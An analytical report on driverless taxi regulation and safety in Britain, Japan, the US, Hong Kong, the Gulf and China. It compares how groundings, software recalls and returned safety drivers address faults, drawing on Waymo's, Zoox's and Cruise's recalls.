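In Britain, a company can test an automated car on public roads without a special permit, provided that a person is ready and able to take control. The government's code of practice allows that person to be outside the vehicle, but Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would begin in London with specialists at the wheel. To carry paying passengers without a safety driver, a company needs a permit for automated passenger services, created by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government brought this part of the Act forward so that pilots could start in spring 2026. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the local licensing authority must also consent, which gives Transport for London a veto in London.

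The rest of the Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027. Regulators will then authorise vehicles as self-driving and license the companies that run them without a driver. The Act's safety standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is closer to the "role-model driver" that Cruise adopted as its target in 2024 than to an average driver.

Japan has allowed driverless operation since April 2023, when changes to its Road Traffic Act took effect. The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, approves the operation after consulting the local mayor. The company must appoint a supervisor for the vehicles. This person can work remotely and does not drive, so the job is closer to a remote assistant's than to a safety driver's.

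Waymo began the first stage in Tokyo in 2025, with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu driving its cars manually to collect data. In the next stage, a person at the wheel supervises while the car drives itself. Only the driverless stage needs the commission's permit. In April 2026, THE CITY still described London and Tokyo as expansion plans.

### Does the safety evidence justify an empty seat?

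Supporters of driverless service rely mainly on Waymo's crash record. A Waymo spokesperson told THE CITY that across 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. Hochul's office also cited growing evidence of safety when it proposed the pilot, according to Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*.

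Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner who now runs a transport research programme at Hunter College, wants "truly independent" studies first. He told THE CITY that the companies had funded or carried out all the research they cite. This is slightly overstated, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published its own comparison, though it too had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Schwartz also objects, and this is harder to answer, that New York's mix of assertive pedestrians, older residents and fast e-bikes is unlike anything Waymo has encountered. Waymo sees "strong foundational similarities" with San Francisco.

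Waymo's tests could have helped settle this, but the company declined to share its findings. The city's transport department said only that Waymo had reported no collisions. Suppose each of the eight cars drove 100 miles a day for seven months, or about 170,000 miles in total. Human drivers with San Francisco's rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Data on the specialists' takeovers would have been much more informative.

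If Waymo's 92 per cent figure carries over to a new city, a law that keeps a human driver in the car also delays a safer service. The harm from the delay depends on the size of the fleet. If each car drove 100 miles a day, a company at the 200-car limit in Allen's bill would cover 7.3 million miles a year. At the human rate in Waymo's Atlanta comparison, human drivers would have about 1.6 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would avoid about 1.5 of them. Four such companies would avoid about six a year. This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, which overstates the benefit because robotaxis also drive empty between riders and take some passengers from buses and trains.

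A driver requirement gives a company little reason to run more than a small fleet, because it would be paying for a driver as well as for the equipment meant to replace one. Opponents can reply that the requirement doesn't forbid the technology, since a company could carry passengers with a specialist on board, as Tesla did in Austin. The argument from delay is still sound, but it was a weak reason to rush the Washington vote, because paid rides were at least a year away whichever way the vote went.

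### Emergencies and local control

A safety driver can move a car out of a fire engine's way within seconds, while most of Waymo's remote assistants cannot move one at all. California has chosen instead to fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The fine gives companies a reason to send someone quickly, but half an hour is a long time at a fire, and a safety driver is the better protection. Whether that justifies putting one in every car depends on how often cars get in the way, which the companies know better than the fire departments do.

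Jefferson notes that Waymo has acknowledged its cars repeatedly failed to stop for loading school buses in Austin, and that NHTSA is investigating a case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a California school. Opponents in New York can cite both as errors an attentive driver might have prevented.

The argument for local control is partly about who writes the rules. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told THE CITY that neither the city nor the state had policies, so companies arriving now would shape them. Waymo wants one framework for the whole state. It also funds A Better Road Forward, a group that began campaigning for driverless cars in September 2026 with a former head of the state's motor vehicle department on its advisory board.

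Allen's testing requirement was a compromise, because companies would have had to produce local evidence but not keep a driver forever. It would not have been very demanding. By the formula used earlier for Cruise, 75,000 miles without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the cars fail less often than about once every 25,000 miles.

### Jobs

Concern about jobs seems to have decided more of these votes than concern about safety. Janeese Lewis George, a Washington councilmember and by then the presumptive next mayor, wrote in October that the city faced a jobs crisis and that rushing to legalise driverless cars would be irresponsible, according to *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate over job losses as well as public safety. In Massachusetts,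 the App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 gig workers. New York City licenses nearly 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild has petitioned to ban even supervised testing statewide.

Allen tried to compromise with the unions. His revised bill would have given rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively and spent part of the fees on retraining those who lost work. Mark Schroeder, the former motor vehicle commissioner on A Better Road Forward's board, says the two sides can work things out. Supporters also argue that some passengers are badly served now. Jefferson cites Rodney Stanford, an advocate with the American Council of the Blind of New York, who said some drivers refuse to take blind passengers who have service dogs.

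A company can respond to doubts about safety by running more tests and publishing the results. But a better crash record does not answer the objection that robotaxis will take drivers' jobs, and may strengthen it, because safer robotaxis would replace drivers sooner. Where lawmakers want to protect drivers' livelihoods, the company has to offer something else, such as a cap on its fleet or money for the people it displaces, though an offer of both was not enough in Washington.

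## Why do Chinese robotaxi companies start abroad with drivers on board?

Chinese robotaxi companies start abroad with people on board mostly for the same reasons Waymo does in London. The host government usually licenses supervised cars first, and a driving record in one country covers only part of what a car has to handle in another. Foreign officials may also find a Chinese record harder to check. For example, neither the operator nor the government has published why more than 100 driverless cars stalled in Wuhan in March 2026.

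Those cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. By mid-2026, its cars had travelled over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a driver, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Its main Chinese competitors abroad are Pony.ai and WeRide. At the end of October, WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

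### How Hong Kong emptied the driver's seat

Apollo Go received Hong Kong's first pilot licence for automated vehicles in November 2024 and started on Airport Island. *車內無司機* (譚, 2026) explains that a backup operator had to sit in the driver's seat.

In February 2026, the city's Transport Department allowed staff in a remote control centre to monitor the cars on Airport Island, with the operator still on board. It then approved tests from 27 July with no operator on board, according to Global Times' *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). The remote centre monitors these cars throughout. None of the reported steps had the operator in the passenger seat, where Cruise put its staff in Houston.

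Adding the remote centre first was sensible because someone in the car could still brake if the connection failed or the remote staff made a mistake. It is unclear whether the staff can steer the cars or only send them guidance.

The department said the remote trials had met its requirements for safety, stability, accuracy and smoothness. Its statement gave no limit for takeovers or lost connections. With operators on board, Apollo Go had also carried passengers, raised its speed to 50 kilometres an hour and run 20 cars at once, according to 香港中通社's *香港自動駕駛測試里數破24萬公里* (2026). It had permission for 50 cars in Hong Kong, 30 of them in the North Lantau project, which includes Airport Island.

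Hong Kong's licence holders had together driven just over 240,000 kilometres by July, a thousandth of Apollo Go's driverless total. Even with no failures, that distance would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that failures happen no more than about once every 80,000 kilometres. The department must therefore have given the mainland record considerable weight, or accepted a good deal of uncertainty in an area where traffic is fairly light.

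The department did not extend the permission to the rest of the city. Apollo Go's cars in nearby Tung Chung and Sunny Bay kept their operators and gained remote operation. Lam (2026), in *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests as Baidu expands trials*, counted seven pilot licences covering 63 vehicles across Hong Kong as of June. In August, the department issued another for four cars linking the high-speed rail station in West Kowloon with the airport railway. Each car has an operator on board who can take over, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicle trial* (2026). Driverless testing on Airport Island was evidently not enough for the department to allow it on busier streets.

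### Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

WeRide has run robotaxis in the Gulf since 2021, according to The Star's *WeRide halts robotaxis in Dubai as Iran war intensifies* (2026). Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Resumes Fully Driverless Testing and Operations in Dubai*, whose text Apollo Go supplied, reports that Apollo Go opened driverless rides to the public in Abu Dhabi in January 2026 and received Dubai's first permit for fully driverless testing the same month. Companies that tested in Dubai before then would have needed someone on board, though it is unclear in which seat.

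By early April, WeRide and Uber had launched a driverless service in the Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim areas of Dubai, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026). WeRide's system was much less mature when it arrived in 2021, so the long wait since then doesn't show how much time Gulf regulators need.

The most specific evidence about what a Gulf regulator looked at comes from Riyadh, the Saudi capital. The regulator said WeRide and Uber added a driverless route there after their cars had completed more than 1,700 trial trips. If all those trips went well, the failure rate was probably below one in 570, but a trial of that size could easily miss a rare fault that causes serious crashes.

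The war with Iran interrupted these programmes in March. WeRide suspended its Dubai fleet but continued in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Pony.ai paused its tests in Doha and Dubai but resumed in Doha within days. The company was still at the testing stage in the region, according to Daily Dispatch's *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* (2026).

Apollo Go's driverless cars also stopped for a time in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, presumably because of the war. Gasgoo reports that they resumed fully driverless operation and mentions no supervised phase beforehand. A stoppage caused by war would give no reason to doubt how the cars drive.

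### Europe and Singapore

WeRide took the operator out of its automated bus at Zurich Airport during 2026 and called the service one of Europe's first fully driverless bus services. It also has a robotaxi service in the canton of Zurich, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. The bus is easier to automate than a robotaxi if, like most airport buses, it repeats a short route. Apollo Go began road tests in Switzerland in June with the bus company PostBus.

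WeRide received Spain's first operating licence for a Level 4 passenger vehicle in September 2026 and plans to launch a commercial service in Madrid by the end of the year (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). The licence allows testing, and WeRide started mapping the Madrid area only after receiving it. Apollo Go took 20 months to get from its first Hong Kong licence to operating with an empty driver's seat. Unless WeRide's supervised phase is far shorter, its Madrid service will probably open with someone on board.

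Apollo Go started road tests in London in late July with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Freenow. The cars drive in the borough of Brent with safety drivers on board, according to Webull. Public rides are due in 2027 if regulators approve.

| Market | Company | Last reported stage | Who is on board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Airport Island | Apollo Go | Driverless testing from 27 July 2026 | Nobody responsible for driving | Global Times |
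| Hong Kong, Tung Chung and Sunny Bay | Apollo Go | Supervised testing, July 2026 | Operator in the driver's seat | 譚 |
| Abu Dhabi | Apollo Go | Public driverless rides since January 2026, with a pause | Passengers only | Gasgoo |
| Dubai | WeRide | Driverless service launched by early April 2026 | Passengers only | Semafor |
| Doha and Dubai | Pony.ai | Testing, March 2026 | Unclear | Daily Dispatch |
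| Zurich Airport | WeRide | Driverless bus | No safety operator | WeRide |
| Madrid | WeRide | Licensed for testing, September 2026 | Unclear | Monika |
| London | Apollo Go | Supervised testing since late July 2026 | Safety driver | Webull |
| Singapore | WeRide | Robotaxi service, size unclear | Unclear | 凤凰网 |

### The Wuhan breakdown and the freeze on new permits

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stalled in the middle of roads across Wuhan, but nobody was hurt. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

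Remote help worked badly for some passengers. One saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited ten, then reached customer service and was told that the network was at fault. Another pressed the emergency button several times, but the calls kept dropping, and it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A team large enough for occasional calls can't cope when a whole fleet needs help at once. Drivers on board might have been able to move the cars out of traffic, though they could not have repaired the system.

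Baidu stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan the next day. On 14 April, three ministries told local authorities across China to inspect their own automated vehicle programmes and supervise testing more closely, as CGTN (2026) reported.

The authorities also stopped issuing new Level 4 licences, so companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, but the ministries' inspection order makes it believable.

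The freeze did not send existing driverless fleets back to supervised driving. Pony.ai said its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally, and WeRide said the same of its services in China. China limited every company's growth but let most of the cars already on the road keep operating, whereas California's DMV has restricted the company whose cars caused concern. Limiting every company made some sense while nobody knew whether other fleets had the same weakness, but it also held back companies that had done nothing wrong.

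China had already frozen approvals from late 2024 to early 2025 to calm Wuhan residents, who had protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

The review after the Wuhan breakdown ended in late June 2026, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

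In Wuhan, residents began posting pictures of Apollo Go cars on the road in early July, some with safety drivers inside. By early August, passengers could book rides again in three districts outside the centre, although users in one of them reported long waits with no car available. Apollo Go had probably run cars without drivers on the same streets before, so using safety drivers there would be a reversal. The evidence comes from social media posts, so it doesn't show how many cars had drivers, who ordered the drivers back or when they left.

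### Did Wuhan slow approvals abroad?

After the breakdown, Apollo Go began tests in Switzerland in June and in London in July, and WeRide received its Spanish licence in September. This is weak evidence that foreign officials were unconcerned about it, because a safety driver can move a stalled car and WeRide had not caused the breakdown.

Hong Kong's decision is much stronger evidence. The Transport Department let Apollo Go remove its operators less than four months after the breakdown. That same month, Wuhan residents were photographing Apollo Go cars with safety drivers inside. If the Wuhan fault lay in the cloud system or the network, as the Chinese reports suggest, it is directly relevant to a test that relies on a remote centre. Baidu may have explained the cause to the department privately. The department may also have reasoned that a few stalled cars on Airport Island would do little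 harm.

The approval could have come sooner without the Wuhan breakdown, which may have prompted extra questions that neither side has published. The dates show only that the breakdown did not block the approval for long.

### Which causes matter most?

Licensing law is the best-supported reason for keeping drivers on board. Hong Kong required an operator in the driver's seat, and Dubai issued a separate permit for driverless tests.

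Driving on the left is another reason for safety drivers in Hong Kong, London and Singapore, but not in the Gulf or Switzerland, where traffic keeps right as in mainland China. Where traffic keeps left, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic and roundabouts run clockwise. Engineers can mirror recordings from the mainland to produce training data, but this also reverses the writing on signs, and the mirrored recordings don't show local driving habits.

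Zhang Xinyu, who heads a smart transport alliance in Hong Kong, told 譚 that the leading companies all come from places that drive on the right and have to adapt to driving on the left. He thought that about a year and a half of trials had probably solved the problem. Baidu's Hong Kong manager also said the cars had adapted after more than a year of testing. Neither gave takeover rates to support this.

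Restrictions on moving maps and recordings between countries could plausibly lengthen the supervised phase, because engineers in China might not be able to use what the cars record abroad. But there is little public evidence that these rules have kept a driver in any particular car.

A cautious local partner could have the same effect. WeRide supplies the technology and remote support abroad, while local partners invest in the fleets and run them. A public transport company worried about losing its passengers' trust could insist on a driver, much as Paccar did with Aurora. But a partner that pays the driver's wages also has a financial reason to remove the driver. It is unclear whether any partner has asked for a longer supervised phase.

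Chinese safety data is hard to check, which probably makes the supervised phase longer but is unlikely to be the main reason for it. A mileage total such as Apollo Go's is useful to a foreign regulator only alongside a complete count of crashes and takeovers. Baidu's silence about Wuhan gives officials good reason to want evidence from their own streets. But Waymo, which publishes its crash rates, also starts abroad with drivers on board, and Hong Kong, Dubai and Abu Dhabi have let Chinese companies remove their drivers.

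China has adopted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard could make safety evidence from China easier to use abroad if companies show foreign regulators the full test results, including failures.

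## After a crash, what does each remedy fix: grounding, recall or a returned driver?

After a crash or a dangerous mistake, a company can ground its cars, repair the software and report a recall, or put safety drivers back. Cruise did all three in the autumn of 2023. Waymo and Zoox have since dealt with faults mostly through groundings and recalls. They own every car in their fleets and can change the software within days, so bringing back drivers is rarely the quickest or cheapest fix.

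| | Grounding | Recall with a software fix | Returned safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Every kind of failure, but only where and when the cars stay off the road | The reported fault, if the fix works | Failures that a person notices in time and can correct |
| How fast it acts | The same day | Nine days to almost four months in the Zoox and Waymo cases below | Days if the company still employs trained drivers, longer if it has to hire them |
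| Main cost | Lost rides | Engineering and testing | Wages for every car on every shift |
| Evidence it produces | None about the driving | A public account of the fault, with dates and numbers | Takeovers and near misses, though a takeover hides what the car would have done |
| Who can order it | The company, or a regulator that issues permits | The company, or NHTSA after an investigation | The company or California's DMV, while a partner such as Paccar can press for it |

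### How a recall works when the company owns the cars

A US recall combines a public report with a duty to repair. Once a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to send NHTSA a report giving the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. With ordinary cars, the manufacturer then writes to the owners, and dealers make the repair for free. NHTSA normally tracks the repairs through eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, as it reminded Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

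A robotaxi company sends new software directly to its own cars, with no outside owners or dealers to contact, and often does so before it files the recall report. When Waymo reported two recalls in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles, it had already fixed one of the faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cruise installed one update on 25 March 2023 and filed the recall in April (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*). In August 2024 it recalled 1,194 systems over software that predated its return to supervised driving that May (Cruise, 2024, *Equipment Recall Report*).

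The fix comes before the recall because the two are separate decisions. Engineers can correct a fault as soon as they understand it, but a company's safety board may take weeks to decide whether it legally counts as a safety defect. Few companies would leave a known fault in their cars in the meantime, and they still have to report a defect they have already repaired. California's rules give them another reason to repair first, because the DMV can immediately suspend deployment of cars with an open recall of their driving system.

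A recall may change nothing on the road by the time a company files it, but it puts the fault on the public record. Waymo's new freeway recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, whereas the DMV's order cited only two. The failures after Waymo's summer repair may have begun a month earlier than the DMV's dates suggest. A recall also gives NHTSA a specific remedy to check. If problems continue, the agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, which can lead to a new or wider recall.

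### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's school-bus fault came from a routine software update dated 20 August 2025, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

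The first known case of a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on a recall after looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

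The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, the latest two days before its statement (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

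The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The vehicles drove with the fault for about two months before the repair, and NHTSA's count may cover a much longer period afterwards. If that period had four times as many school days, and the fix cut the rate by two-thirds, there would have been a third more incidents after the fix than before. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate.

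At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update could not have corrected the assistant's answer. A safety driver in the car would have had a much better view of the bus, although five other vehicles also passed it illegally during the same stop.

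Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons when students were using the buses, but did not ask for safety drivers. Waymo refused the request because it believed its fix already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

The district's request for a pause around school times was sensible, and it would have cost far less than bringing drivers back. If each of the 3,067 recalled cars ran 16 hours a day, Waymo would have needed about 8,600 people working 40-hour weeks to staff them all. At an assumed $30 an hour, the drivers would have cost almost $1.5 million a day. With a pause, Waymo would have lost a few hours of rides on school days, in two of its cities. The pause would also have protected children whatever the cause of the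 error, including a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

### Flooded roads

Waymo's flooding recall shows how a partial grounding can fail. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The water swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Next Web attributed the incident to the lack of a rule requiring the car to stop for water in its path.

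The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the fault had probably existed for four years before a flood exposed it. Waymo restricted its service the same day. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo had no final remedy yet, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report once it had one.

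The interim limits had been in place for a month when, on 20 May, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. The Next Web reported that the storm had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning. Restrictions that depend on forecasts and warnings work only if these arrive before the flooding. Waymo then halted all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been paused since late April.

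Safety drivers would probably have prevented many of these incidents, since most people can see a flooded road and the cars were already slowing down. One Atlanta passenger told AJC (2026) that her Waymo got stuck in water three times on one trip. But Waymo would have needed drivers ready in every city whenever a storm was possible. Halting service for a few hours or days is simpler, and it keeps people out of cars that might drive into deep water.

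### Zoox grounds first

Zoox has usually stopped its cars sooner than Cruise did. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that the system could predict with too much confidence that a car edging out of a driveway would keep moving, and plan its path around that prediction. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles that day. Two days later, after establishing that the problem arose only above 40 mph, it resumed driverless operation in areas where its vehicles never exceeded that speed. It had updated the whole fleet by 17 April.

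A month later, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. The sensors could lose track of a person lying right next to a stopped vehicle, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). This fault is similar to the one behind the Cruise dragging. Zoox again stopped driverless operation on the day of the crash and resumed 13 days later with new software, whereas Cruise had kept its driverless cars running for more than three weeks after the dragging.

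Zoox didn't ground its fleet for every fault. Between late August and early December 2025, it found 62 cases in which its vehicles had unnecessarily crossed a lane line near a junction, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. It kept the vehicles on the road while it looked for the causes. An update in November addressed only some of the causes, and a second followed in December (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025). There had been no collisions, but by the time Zoox had found several dozen cases, there was quite a strong case for pausing, or at least for avoiding the worst junctions.

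Zoox could not have addressed faults in its robotaxis by putting drivers in them, because the vehicles have no traditional manual controls (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025). That recall concerned sudden braking near cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA had been investigating after two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions, and it closed the case once Zoox had updated the software, according to Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles after Amazon's robotaxi unit updates software*. Zoox did use drivers to test its repairs, running both of its spring 2025 updates in ordinary cars with someone at the wheel before releasing them to the robotaxis.

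Zoox's latest recall came after an empty robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire on 20 June 2026. A remote worker guided it back out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the company had experienced no other event of this kind.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, based on three weeks of simulation and searches of old driving data. That is rarer than the one in five million miles used earlier, so Cruise's supervised driving in 2024 was very unlikely to test the repair.

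| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy in the cars | Filed | Did the fault recur? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, driving on after hitting a person | 950 | Supervised cars only, by 2 November 2023 | 7 November 2023 | Barely tested | Cruise, NHTSA |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | Violations continued, at least one from another cause | Waymo, NTSB |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Yes, within a month | NHTSA, Transport Topics |
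| Zoox, cars leaving driveways | 270 | 16 and 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | Not in its later recalls | Zoox |
| Zoox, person on the ground | 270 | 21 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Not in its later recalls | Zoox |
| Zoox, crossing lane lines | 332 | 7 November and 19 December 2025 | 22 December 2025 | The first update fixed only some causes | Zoox |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | 15 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Not by the date of filing | Zoox |

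### Does a person at the wheel catch the error?

A returned driver makes the road safer only if they are paying attention when the system fails. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events, and a safety driver in a car that drives well for hours has little else to do. In Uber's fatal crash in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, the participants missed more hazards and took longer to react to the ones they saw. They also found the task demanding and stressful, which suggests boredom isn't the only problem.

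Keeping a driver's eyes on the road doesn't always prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Many seem to have assumed that the car would avoid it.

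Estimates of takeover time vary widely. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency.

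These results don't apply directly to safety drivers. Most of the participants were ordinary motorists, whereas a safety driver is trained and is supposed to watch the whole time. But in many of the experiments, an alarm sounded when the person had to take over. A car that has misread a closed lane gives no alarm, because the system hasn't detected the error. The driver has to notice the mistake and decide that the car isn't about to correct it.

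To keep drivers alert, operators can limit shifts, schedule breaks, ban phones and use a camera to detect drowsiness or a wandering gaze. Cruise put two people in each car in Phoenix, and Waymo's specialists comment on the driving as they go, which gives them something to do. The test-track result suggests that drivers also need practice with cars that fail without warning, since a camera can't detect what they expect the car to do.

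Even an attentive driver can make things worse by braking suddenly or grabbing the wheel when the system was working correctly. In an invented example, a faulty system makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles, and a driver catches 70 per cent of them but causes 0.5 new ones, which brings the total down to 3.5. If a repair then cuts the system's own errors to 0.5 per million miles, the same driver brings the total to 0.65, slightly more than the system would make alone. A returned driver is therefore most useful between the discovery of a fault and its repair.

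### How far the car goes before the driver acts

At 65 miles per hour, or about 95 feet per second, a car travels about 240 feet during a 2.5-second takeover before the driver changes its speed or direction.

Suppose the car is heading for a lane that a road crew has closed with cones, and the system doesn't recognise the closure. If it had, it would have started braking gently about 470 feet away. The driver expects this, waits one second past that point for the braking to begin, and then takes 2.5 seconds to take over, which leaves about 135 feet. Even braking hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the car reaches the cones at about 37 miles per hour. If the driver took over in one second instead of 2.5, the car could stop almost 80 feet before the cones.

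If rain or a truck hides the cones until the car is 250 feet away, even the quicker driver can't stop in time. Steering back into the open lane may take less room than stopping, but that lane has to be clear. So a returned driver offers partial protection at freeway closures, and good protection only if the driver is unusually alert or suspects early that the system has missed something.

Errors that unfold slowly give the driver much more time. A car that starts a wrong turn into a closed street at 10 miles per hour travels about 37 feet in 2.5 seconds and can then stop in another 5 feet. The driver may also have seen the turn signal come on well before the turn.

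The school-bus error was slower still. A car that pulls away from rest at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity moves about 10 feet in 2.5 seconds. A person at the wheel would usually have time to stop it, although a child crossing in front of the car might be less than 10 feet away. Waymo left its driver's seats empty after this error, which a driver would have been well placed to catch. Its specialists now supervise freeway driving, where they have less time to intervene.

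### Matching the remedy to the fault

A company can choose a narrow grounding if it knows where and when a fault is likely to appear, as Zoox did with its 40 mph limit. If it doesn't know, it should stop driverless operation more widely until it does. Returning a safety driver to the car is a reasonable substitute for the wider stop when errors develop slowly enough for a person to correct them.

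Waymo's second November recall was for a missing-rule fault of this slower kind, in which cars did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled. The company addressed it with a software update, and Hogan noted in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that the taxis "aren't going anywhere".

| Type of fault | Example | First step | What repairs it | What a returned driver adds |
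|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare perception error | Zoox losing track of a person on the ground | Ground the fleet until engineers know which conditions cause it | A software update, tested in simulation and on a closed course | Some protection if the error is slow, but little evidence about the repair |
| Missing rule | Waymo driving into floodwater | Keep cars away from the situation, with a wide margin | A new rule, tested on staged versions of the situation | Good protection at low speed, less on a freeway |
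| Hardware fault | A backup brake that may not work | Ground every vehicle with the part | A replacement part | Protection only if the wheel and pedals still work without the part |
| Poor disclosure | Cruise's silence about the dragging | A regulator suspends driverless operation and demands the full records | New reporting procedures and outside checks on them | Nothing towards the disclosure, though it limits the danger while the facts are unclear |

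## Do programmes that bring drivers back usually end?

Too few programmes have brought drivers back to show whether they usually end. Cruise's robotaxi business closed after the company put people back at the wheel. Aurora and Waymo also did so, but later ran vehicles without them again. Pony.ai never reported a return to driverless testing in California, but its driverless business grew in China. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had never removed its drivers.

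### Which cases count

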